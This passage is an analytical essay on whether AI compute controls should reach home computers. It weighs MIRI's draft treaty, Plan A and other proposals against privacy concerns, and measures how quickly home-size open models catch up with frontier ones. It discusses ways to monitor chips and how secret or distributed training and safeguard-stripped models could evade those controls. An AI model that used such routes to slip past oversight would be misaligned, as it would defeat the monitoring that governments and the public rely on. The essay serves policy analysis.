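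At MIRI's ratio, someone would need more than about 50 to 160 home PCs to cross the threshold. Read literally, the definition could also cover a large gaming café or an office with several hundred ordinary PCs. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet, and the annex would have to address such cases.

The treaty also limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. The time each limit allows can be worked out from the H100's rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second:

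time = operations in the run ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 990 trillion per second)

| Operations in the run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one home PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor it | 7 days | 1 to 3 years |
| More than 10²³ | No further training of an existing model | 10 weeks | 10 to 32 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | No training at all | 2 years | 96 to 320 years |

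Real runs never reach the rated speed, so these times are too short. They still support MIRI's claim that the limits leave out most household use. An unmonitored cluster just under the hardware limit is a bigger problem. Its owner could pass the first training limit in a week or two with no inspector on site, and the authorities would have to learn of it from whistleblowers or intelligence work.

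Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Several strong models of 2025 are only just above the highest limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People already run gpt-oss-120B on expensive laptops. Under the treaty nobody could train another model on that scale, but owners could keep using the copies they have.

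The hardware limit is twice the figure that the book gave as clearly safe, and the treaty's technical body could change it. If better algorithms ever forced inspectors to lower it to a single H100-equivalent, a household with four good gaming PCs could exceed it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between AI companies ends badly. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

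The two governments would register and inspect chip factories, the buyers of AI chips and the data centres that house them. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of Plan A but is not listed as an author, describes the search for existing chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of them, because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. It accepts missing the other 1.5% because a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Smuggling makes the sales records less useful because they show a chip's last legal buyer, who may no longer have it.

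Phones and laptops would stay outside this system, for reasons Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He says Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, or hundreds of millions of devices. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not in secret. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier run, and it used dedicated AI chips.

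This estimate is reassuring about secret government projects, but it is less relevant to projects that operate openly. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several data centres from training by volunteers, and warn that such methods could make AI projects harder to detect and to shut down. A government might know all about a volunteer project and still have no single place to close. At 0.1% of frontier scale this is a distant worry, but the required share of the world's devices would fall as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a model that needs 5 to 10% of today's devices would need 0.6 to 1.1% of them two years later.

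Plan A tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, but it also requires companies to publish theirs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted security clearances for researchers and limits on publication. One of the plan's authors replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if governments had the will. Alexander concedes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, neither country could trust such a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. Plan A aims to finish its safety work before then.

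If the world seemed on track to make about twice as much consumer computing hardware as it does now, the plan's fallback would be for governments to cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or cap only chips that can train AI. Without an economic boom, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Alexander expects manufacturers to redesign their chips, after which governments could lift the limits. Owners would keep the devices they had.

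A redesign would be difficult, because training a model and running one use much the same arithmetic. Large training runs depend on chips exchanging data quickly, so designers might limit that speed instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on fast networking or general-purpose ability, to steer buyers towards machines as restricted as games consoles. The trigger also responds only to how much hardware factories make, so it would not respond if a better algorithm made existing hardware dangerous.

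Alexander mainly addresses the charge that chip regulation means a surveillance state. He compares Plan A with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. He guesses that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for annoying regulation, while most people would notice nothing. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chip makers to check their customers' identities and security, with little protest.

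The comparison supports him as long as the exemption lasts. But American pharmacies also record each patient's purchases of these medicines in a database that doctors can consult, and Plan A requires no such record for laptop buyers. If governments later had to control consumer chips individually, owners could probably expect rules similar to those for the medicines.

### Can those with the most computing power protect everyone else?

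Aarne and Petrie argue that better algorithms usually help large developers too, so whoever has the most computing power will probably keep the strongest models. Those developers can then use their models to build defences against smaller ones. On this view, regulators need to govern only the leading models of the day, and can let an ability spread once defences against it exist. The argument does not depend on home computers staying too weak to train a model that would be dangerous today.

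The first half of this argument is fairly strong. Pilz and colleagues make a similar argument, and developers with more computing power may well keep their advantage in contests where being ahead matters most, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. The second half holds only if a defence is possible, is ready before others catch up, and reaches the people who would be attacked.

The defenders may not have long before attackers can use equally capable models. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public because of its potential for harm. In the meantime, software companies can use the stronger models to find and repair flaws, but the operators of hospitals and power stations have to install the repairs. Scher and colleagues expect AI systems to be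 able to attack critical infrastructure for some time before its operators have secured it.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because a vaccine or a better air filter has to be manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone. Scher and colleagues give these weapons as a possible example of a technology that is cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. They do not think defence can be relied on, and their treaty does not depend on it. Plan A recommends substantial spending on biological defence but strongly favours prevention, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, which quotes the plan at length. Of the three proposals, only Aarne and Petrie's depends heavily on the strong protecting the weak. That argument is weakest for biological weapons, the threat that matters most on home devices, because an attacker needs a model of a certain ability and gains little from having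 the best one.

### Harm from running a model

Limits on computing clusters do little to stop someone from running a finished model at home. All three proposals therefore need some other way of keeping dangerous models off personal devices.

Aarne and Petrie would keep the weights secure. They accept that malicious people could use gaming cards to run models and to fine-tune them (adjust them with a little extra training), but think such people would be unlikely to get hold of a powerful model if developers kept it on protected chips. This demands a lot of the protection, because by their own analysis, breaking the rules on training would require compromising a large number of chips, whereas stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one.

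A developer can also publish the weights deliberately. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that nobody can recall weights once they are released, and that users can remove safeguards with minimal effort. Thousands of models without safeguards already circulate. Protected chips would not prevent the spread of these models unless governments also restricted publication, so the exemption for gaming cards depends on a rule about distributing models.

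Scher and colleagues propose to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Their limit of 16 H100s would help little once such a model existed, since a few graphics cards might be enough to run it.

Plan A deals with the problem most directly. After 2030, the United States and China would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. Plan A warns that secret projects could use such models to speed up their AI research, and that terrorists could remove the safeguards and design biological weapons. Nobody would search private computers for older models. To keep power from concentrating, companies would have to publish their research, so that others with enough computing power could build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

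Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a $10 billion model in 2030. He is more worried that a government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish research.

The ban's timing is also a problem. If open-weight models match Fable and Mythos by the middle of 2027, developers will have more than three years to publish stronger ones before the ban begins. Many will be too large for home devices at first, but by Epoch AI's estimate, a top gaming card would be able to run equally capable models within about a year. Plan A therefore assumes that the world can live with whatever models people can download by 2030. If one of those models proved dangerous, governments could rely only on police work and defence, as in Aarne and Petrie's worst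 case.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that banning the publication of new open-weight models would also force anyone who wants an advanced model to run it on computers that governments can monitor. Plan A proposes that some services keep no record of what customers write, but the essay says the plan would fully guarantee this on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with up to 100 billion with no guarantee. A Plan A co-author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use. Without the ban, home computers would keep receiving stronger models, and their exemption would again depend on whether defenders could keep up.

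## The view that owners should keep control of their machines

Plan A and the other two proposals leave home computers alone mainly because restricting them would be impractical or achieve little. Other writers would object even to restrictions that worked. Some want there to be a large stock of devices that governments cannot easily reach, to protect owners' privacy and limit the power of whoever would run the controls. Others see the devices as idle computing capacity that a country could use.

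### Uranium and general-purpose chips

Supporters of controls on AI chips often compare the chips with uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two supply chains. Processing plants turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or, with much more enrichment, bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both chains include slow, expensive steps that inspectors can watch. Governments track nuclear material with serial numbers, export controls and international inspections, and there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. Chips may be easier to track, because a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers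 make each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control.

Critics reply that uranium in large quantities has few uses besides making electricity or bombs, so inspectors can watch the fuel without knowing what any household does with the electricity. Chips can run many kinds of programs, and a processor running a chatbot does the same kind of arithmetic whether the chatbot is explaining photosynthesis or how to prepare a toxin. Telling the two apart requires examining the text or the model. One critic, who had advised the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a method that would block only the most dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

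The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow made a broader version of this argument before today's chatbots existed. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, Doctorow (2011) compared cars with wheels. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars and still leave them working as cars, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Doctorow thinks computers are like wheels in this respect, because engineers cannot build a computer that runs every program except those a government dislikes. The closest they can get is a computer that can run every program, with extra software that watches what the owner runs and stops some of it.

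A restriction need not invade privacy, since a filter could check requests on the device itself and refuse some of them without telling anyone. But the filter would be useless if the owner could remove it or install a model that ignored it, so the device would have to reject any software that some authority had not approved. Governments have considered such locks for legitimate reasons. Doctorow recalls that the American telecoms regulator asked whether to require them on radios controlled by software, since a reprogrammed baby monitor might interfere with air traffic control. A filter for AI models would also make mistakes, because the same question about a pathogen may come from a nurse or an attacker. Doctorow's objection therefore still applies to a filter that protects the owner's privacy.

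The best reply is Scott Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten that governments license many goods with both good and bad uses, such as addictive medicines, without watching everyone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A government could therefore inspect the owners of these data-centre chips and leave nearly every other computer alone.

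That is a good answer for data centres, but Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power cannot reliably reach the small machines that run a finished model. Someone who knows how to design a nuclear weapon still needs uranium, whereas someone who downloads a dangerous model's weights skips the expensive step of training and may need only a gaming card. The comparison with uranium therefore supports controls on the places where developers train dangerous models, and perhaps on publishing the weights, but offers little support for controls on home computers.

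### The power of whoever runs the controls

Sastry and colleagues also warn that central authority over large amounts of computing would concentrate power that is fairly widely spread today. Companies might influence the authority for their own benefit, a government might use it to suppress dissent, and an attacker might take over a switch meant to shut down chips. The former export-control adviser argues that severe controls over such an important resource would give whoever ran them great power, and that in a period of democratic decline that person or party might use it to stay in office permanently. The adviser thinks this could be worse than human extinction, but objects mainly to severe controls and considers some export controls and identity checks on buyers justifiable.

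Even a minor authority can abuse control over other people's computers. Doctorow cites a school district near Philadelphia that lent students laptops with software for covert remote surveillance. By his account, the district photographed students thousands of times, at school and at home, sometimes while they slept.

In countries that buy their AI chips abroad, controls built into the chips could give a foreign government control over owners' machines. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, notes that the chip market is extremely concentrated and that AI may give any country that controls it an economic advantage.

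*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, from the newsletter From the New World, attacks Sastry and colleagues' idea of an international chip register. The writer expects that a state which insists on knowing everything about an industry will eventually want to run it. Yet the writer thinks restricting hardware is far easier to reconcile with individual rights than restricting software or research. In theory, the writer would accept a neutral cap on computing power as a compromise, because one number would apply to every company, whereas a licensing office could favour established firms. The writer doubts that politicians would ever pass such a cap.

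*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* also argues that Sastry and colleagues offer no protection against total state control. This is unfair, because they propose laws limiting what regulators may demand and do, with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. A better complaint is that a later government could remove these safeguards and keep the controls. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point about Plan A, which has elaborate penalties for a country that abandons the deal but none for a government that breaks its promise not to keep some users' messages. A commenter on the essay argued more generally that any plan limiting the power of the governments and companies carrying it out has an almost identical version without the limits, which those governments and companies would have reason to prefer.

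The Plan A co-author who replied to the essay said that a government could turn any of the rival plans authoritarian too, and that most of them would allow worse surveillance. Leaving AI unregulated may also concentrate power. Alexander fears that one company could win the race, take over much of the world's paid work, and then merge with its government or fall under its control. He adds that AI companies already watch their users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police.

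Alexander mentions the case to show that monitoring already exists and would not begin with Plan A. But it is also a good argument for local inference, since no employee can read a conversation that never leaves the user's laptop. That privacy could matter a great deal under a repressive government. Home computers would do much less to restrain the government itself, which could run stronger models, and many more copies of them, in its data centres. A government could still use AI to make its rule permanent, which is the former adviser's worst case, even if every household owned a good graphics card.

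### Limits that go out of date

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, said in 2023 that capping the computing power used for models is like capping the number of transistors in electronics, and that it "won't age well", according to Simon Willison's Weblog. He would regulate harmful uses and monopolies instead.

Chollet was writing about models, but the security specialist Alec Muffett expects governments to apply such limits to homes. In *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, he predicts laws that cap the computing power a person may own and make anyone above the cap register and pay taxes. He compares this with the old idea that nobody needs more than 640 kilobytes of memory. He also doubts that limits on scale stop determined criminals, who find ways around them while amateurs give up.

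A fixed limit can become too strict, as ordinary machines grow powerful enough to cross it, or too loose, as dangerous abilities come to need less computing power than it allows. For large training runs, the limit becomes too loose much sooner. The American executive order of 2023 would have made cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers buying enough computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues put the price of that much computing at no less than $100 million in 2024. Alexander says the price of computation falls by 30% a year, so the time until it costs $10,000 is

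t = log(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 26 years

But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁴ in about four years. The limit would fail to cover dangerous training runs roughly two decades before it affected households.

Muffett's cap on home computers would have both problems. At the same rate of price decline, a $4,000 machine just under the cap would cost $2,000 two years later, and ordinary buyers would soon reach the cap. The machines it still allowed would also run better models. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues found in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) that the best model for a personal or workstation machine answered 23% of their test questions successfully in 2023 and 71% in 2025, though part of that gain came from newer machines with more memory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining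 chip* (2026) makes a similar case against relying on export controls, arguing that developers now depend less on raw computing power.

Sastry and colleagues accept much of this and recommend that regulators review their limits at least once a year. They see controls on computing power mainly as a way to influence when an ability becomes widely available, which gives society time to prepare. A limit that becomes useless in four years could still be worth having if people used those years to build defences. Yearly revision is practical for a rule that covers a few large companies, but it would be much harder for home computers, because manufacturers plan new chips years ahead and shops would have stock they could no longer sell.

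### Home computers as a national resource

Dunnmon and colleagues, the Stanford group that wants tax breaks for local inference, have an economic reason to welcome the installed base. They think that electricity connections hold back American AI more than a shortage of chips does. Data centres wait in long queues to join the grid, and local opposition has contributed to the cancellation of projects worth $18 billion and the delay of others worth $46 billion. Homes and offices already have power. Their estimate that PCs and Macs would add 30 to 40% to the country's inference capacity comes from multiplying the number of devices by their speed, in trillions of operations a second:

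(70 million PCs × 150) ÷ (14 million data-centre chips × 2,000) = 0.375

They also estimate that the United States could answer two to four times as many "single-turn" queries (one question and one answer) if software sent the easy ones to small models on people's own devices and the rest to the cloud. The number rises faster than capacity because a small model needs less computation. Their example uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, compared with 22 billion in the cloud, or about 6.1 times less. With local capacity at 37.5% of the data centres', the largest possible gain is

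1 + 0.375 × 6.1 ≈ 3.3 times

Even at 40%, the gain would be about 3.4 times, so the top of their range cannot be reached under their own assumptions. If the sorting software chose correctly only 60% of the time, the gain would be 2.1 times.

Real gains would probably be much smaller. The calculation has every PC running AI at full speed, which would include answering strangers' questions while its owner slept. It also relies on a finding by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that small models can handle 88.7% of single-turn queries. They reached that figure by choosing the best of more than 20 models for each query. A real device would hold a few models at most, and its software would have to predict which queries they could answer.

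Local inference isn't more energy-efficient in itself either. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that sorting queries between smaller local models and a large cloud model with 80% accuracy would use 64% less energy than sending them all to the cloud model. However, they attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, which data centres could also run. On identical models, data-centre chips gave at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. Processing 64 requests together instead of one at a time raised these chips' accuracy per unit of energy by a further factor of 11 to 20. The national case for home devices therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to connect new data centres to the grid, although local inference also keeps sensitive data at home and works during cloud outages.

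This proposal does not require governments to give up regulation. Dunnmon and colleagues want to keep export controls on advanced chips, which they regard as the main constraint on Chinese AI. A ban on publishing dangerous new models would leave most of the capacity they describe, because small models handle the everyday queries. A tight limit on the memory of new PCs would harm their plan more. The plan might make home devices easier to regulate, since companies would supply the software that sorts the queries, and a government could give those companies instructions. The government would have less influence over a hobbyist who chose every program on the machine.

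### Whether governments can restrict home computers, and whether they should

In his talk, Doctorow predicts that bans on particular programs will fail to prevent what they target, and objects that governments will end up requiring spyware in everyone's computers as they try. The prediction and the objection could each be right without the other. Many phones run only software their makers have approved, so it is clearly possible to control a mass-market device to a large extent, whether or not it should be done. Barnett, by contrast, wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development and fears that home computers will make this impossible. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* treats hardware as easy to restrict but still warns against most ways a government might use that power.

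Evidence that restrictions can work would not answer the objection that they are oppressive. If manufacturers found a reliable way to block certain models on new chips, people who had opposed restrictions only because they expected them to fail would have to reconsider, but people who opposed them as oppressive would have more to worry about. Restrictions that fail could also harm owners. Doctorow compares lawmakers, who answer each failed rule with a stricter one, to the woman in the nursery rhyme who swallows a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider. If a government built surveillance to stop people from running a banned model, the surveillance might remain even if the ban failed.

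If enough people already own computers without built-in controls, a later government would find those computers hard to restrict. For someone who expects governments to abuse control over computers, this is the best reason to welcome the devices. But a government with good reasons to act would face the same difficulty, and Doctorow expects that some programs will alarm even him.

Barnett and the former adviser both want to prevent something that could not be undone. Barnett argues for acting early to stop dangerous models from spreading beyond recall, and the adviser argues against severe controls to avoid a government that nobody can remove. Choosing between their positions depends partly on how likely each outcome seems, and neither has happened yet. A rule against publishing dangerous models would reduce both risks somewhat, because it would limit the spread of such models without restricting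 home computers, but officials would still decide which new models the public could own.

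## What personal devices can do, and how long they stay in use

How much any restriction could achieve depends partly on how long it takes before someone can run a new ability of the best models at home, since that is the time a government has to respond. It also depends on how long owners keep their devices, which determines how quickly a rule on new sales could change what people own.

### How far a gaming card trails the best models

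In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to run on a single top gaming card performed as well on four tests as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one such card, then cost under $2,500. The tests were GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index; and LMArena, which rates models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer.

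The same data can be used to follow one model, GPT-4o, through all four tests. OpenAI released it in May 2024, when it was one of the strongest models.

| Test | GPT-4o's score | First home-size model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview (56), November 2024 | 6.5 months |
| Intelligence Index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview (32), November 2024 | 6.5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (74), January 2025 | 8 months |
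| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B (1,363), March 2025 | 10 months |

In August 2025, the best model small enough to run at home scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, while the new GPT-5 scored 69.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the delay in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Its data include a suspicious case, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B. With only 4 billion parameters, the model scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, one point above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it scored 52 on MMLU-Pro, where Claude scored 77. Tuning may not fully explain the gap, because a small model can learn to reason through a problem but has little room to store facts. Either way, Hunyuan's GPQA score is a poor guide to its other abilities.

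The delay was similar in 2026. By April, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), two models with about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On an index of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. But the two small models did much worse than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers. They scored −42 and −45, and GPT-5 scored −10.

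This unevenness matters for regulation because different dangers depend on different abilities. Breaking into a computer system is agentic work, where home models have caught up fastest. Someone trying to make a biological weapon probably needs more obscure knowledge and has more to lose from a model's confident error. A model connected to the internet can look up some of what it doesn't know, so gaps in its knowledge offer only partial protection. Epoch AI concluded in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any ability at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which complicates regulation. This is a fair reading of the test scores, except that "any" is too strong.

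### The strongest open-weight models need servers

The most recent measurement is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, 2026. It covers open-weight models of every size, so it does not update Epoch AI's figure for gaming cards. For each major release, Raschka measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which uses the same scale over time.

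The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. These delays grow by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. Several earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind at launch.

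Neither of the leading models, Kimi and Ergo, fits on a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi website calls its model "3T-class", which means about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 TB, about the memory of twelve of the largest consumer laptops. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and needs 550 GB. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough for Ergo but not quite enough for Kimi. A small company or university laboratory can therefore come within months of the frontier, but a household has to wait for someone to fit the same ability into a smaller model.

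Other measurements give longer delays for the large models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a delay of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The top open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is already good enough to do damage. In an October 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes.

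The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. If home-size models are also about four months further behind on private tests, Epoch AI's gap of 6 to 12 months would become 10 to 16.

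Some evidence suggests that models small enough to run at home have nearly caught up with the large open ones. In August 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters and level with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cloud model from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with different tests, so old and new scores cannot be compared. On the new version, the same Qwen model scores 20 and Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, scores 28, so the tie with OpenAI's model lasted only a few months.

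All these delays are measured from the date a company releases a closed model. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that tested models before release would therefore get more warning than the published figures suggest, and one that waited for a public demonstration would get less.

### What people run in practice

Owners do not always run the strongest model their hardware can hold. The best evidence comes from a study of about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for local inference, and that anyone on the internet could reach. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelLabs and Silas Cutler of Censys, a company that maps the internet, made 7.2 million observations of these computers over about a year. Bernadett-Shapiro describes the study in Computer Weekly's *The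 silent substrate*.

The typical server ran a model with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of observations used 4-bit compression. At 4 bits, the weights of a model this size take up 4 to 7 GB, well within the capacity of a 16 GB graphics card. Most servers ran models from two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

Home connections accounted for roughly 35% of the servers, and the three big cloud platforms together accounted for about the same share. Smaller cloud providers hosted the largest share, 32.8%, of the servers that had a model running when the researchers looked. A third of the servers appeared only once. About 13%, some 23,000 machines, produced 76% of the observations and stayed online for four to five months on average. It seems that people have tried models on many home machines, but that most of the steady work happens on rented servers.

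The study has a large gap because it could find only computers that accept connections from strangers. It would miss people who run a model on a laptop for private use, as well as users of other programs. Home internet addresses can also change, so one computer may be counted more than once. Bernadett-Shapiro calls 175,000 a floor for the number of machines in use. That is still tiny compared with an installed base in the hundreds of millions, which fits Counterpoint Research's observation that many more people own capable phones than regularly use the capability.

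Price is one reason to use a cloud model instead of running one on a personal device. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance in the cloud had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In November 2026, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.15 per task on the Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, scored 8 points lower and cost $0.59 per task on its developer's own service, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Someone with a suitable computer could run Inkling 2 Mini and pay only for electricity, but would prefer the weaker model only if they cared about privacy, independence or the absence of safeguards.

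People with harmful aims have a reason to care about the last of these. The researchers found 1,385 servers, or 0.8% of the total, set up for writing malware or attacking computer systems. Some appeared to belong to legitimate security researchers, who often could not be distinguished from attackers. Low average use is therefore weak evidence that home devices are harmless.

The study also suggests that a new model can quickly reach devices people already own, since Alibaba's Qwen3 became the fourth most common model on these servers within days of its release. Bernadett-Shapiro concludes that traditional regulation cannot reach the machines, and that influence has to come from those who decide which models exist and what safety measures they include. He opposes restricting open models because he thinks operators would switch to another model family, and Qwen would become the default if American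 companies withdrew.

### Old devices gain new abilities

Without any added memory, a computer can run more capable models as developers release better ones of similar size. In Epoch AI's data on models small enough to run at home, Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 in September 2024 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Ten months later, another Qwen model of nearly the same size, about 31 billion parameters, scored 53.

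Hugging Face's article on Apple's top laptops attributes their improvement mainly to the models: mixture-of-experts designs, better compression, and training that teaches small models to reason step by step. The processor's memory read speed rose by only about half over the two years. By May 2026, the extra memory of an expensive laptop no longer added much to the score on this index. The best model for 128 GB scored 47, and Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 GB, scored 46.

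In a talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman described the same change on the RTX 3090, a graphics card Nvidia launched in 2020. He once used it to run Llama 2. By 2026 it was running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that he considers better than the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Running an open model that could work as a coding agent took at least four of these cards in the summer of 2025 and one a year later.

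These examples show that a cap on memory can stop working as smaller models improve. Suppose a government had wanted to keep the 405-billion-parameter Llama off home computers when Meta released it in July 2024. At 4 bits its weights need about 200 GB, so a cap of 64 GB on new computers would have seemed to leave a wide margin. Within 21 months, a model that Osman considers better needed 15 GB. A cap low enough to exclude that model would also have ruled out every graphics card with 16 GB or more, and by July 2026 more than a third of the players in Steam's survey had one.

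Newer designs also help machines with slow memory. Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through half of its 24 layers three times, which lets it do more calculation with fewer stored weights. It matches Qwen3.8 27B on the rebuilt index with about a fifth as many active parameters, although it uses 38% more tokens per task. Smaller machines benefit too. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a score of 11 for MiniCPM5-15B, a Chinese model whose weights would take up about 7.5 GB at 4 bits. The best laptop-size models score 20 but need twice as much memory.

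A hardware rule therefore cannot freeze the capability of devices already in use. It can limit the memory and speed of new devices, but what people can do with existing ones depends on the best published model that fits them. Published weights also remain available, so the best model a working device can run never gets worse. A rule on distributing models could slow the improvement of both old and new devices.

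Nobody knows how long the improvement can continue. Hugging Face's article calculates that the score of the best laptop model doubled every 10.7 months and extends the trend to about 75 by May 2027. That forecast treats index points as a fixed unit, like kilograms or metres, but they aren't one: Qwen3.8's score fell from 52 to 20 when the index was rebuilt. Facts also take up room in a model's weights, so a small model's knowledge may stop improving before its reasoning does. By December 2026 Qwen3.8 27B scored −6 on AA-Omniscience, far better than the −42 of Qwen3.5 27B in April, but a model can improve this score by guessing less, so the gain in knowledge may be smaller than it looks. Long documents remain a practical limit, because laptops run models 30 to 50% slower once the input exceeds about 10,000 tokens.

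Osman forecast in AI Engineer (2026) that a 32 GB gaming card would run a model that matched GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, by late 2027. In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the index. If the index is right, the forecast came true more than a year early, but the smaller model probably still falls short in ways the index did not measure. Osman's date may yet prove reasonable for everyday work.

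### How quickly new devices replace old ones

A rule on new sales works only as people replace their devices. If sales are steady and every device lasts exactly L years, the installed base contains equal numbers of devices of every age up to L. Over the next t years, owners discard the oldest ones, which make up t/L of the total. The share of the old stock still in use is then

1 − t/L

If we assume, for illustration, that PCs last six years, half of those in use when a rule takes effect will still be in use three years later (1 − 3/6 = 0.5). Phones last nearly four years, and a good graphics card can pass through several owners.

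| Years after the rule | Devices last 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 38% |

The formula gives the fastest turnover possible for a given average lifetime. Real lifetimes vary, and some of the devices that break in the first three years will be new ones bought under the rule, so fewer of the old ones disappear. If devices broke at random, regardless of age, with the same average lifetime of six years, the share of old devices remaining after t years would be e^(−t/6). This is 61% after three years and 37% after six, when the simple formula gives zero.

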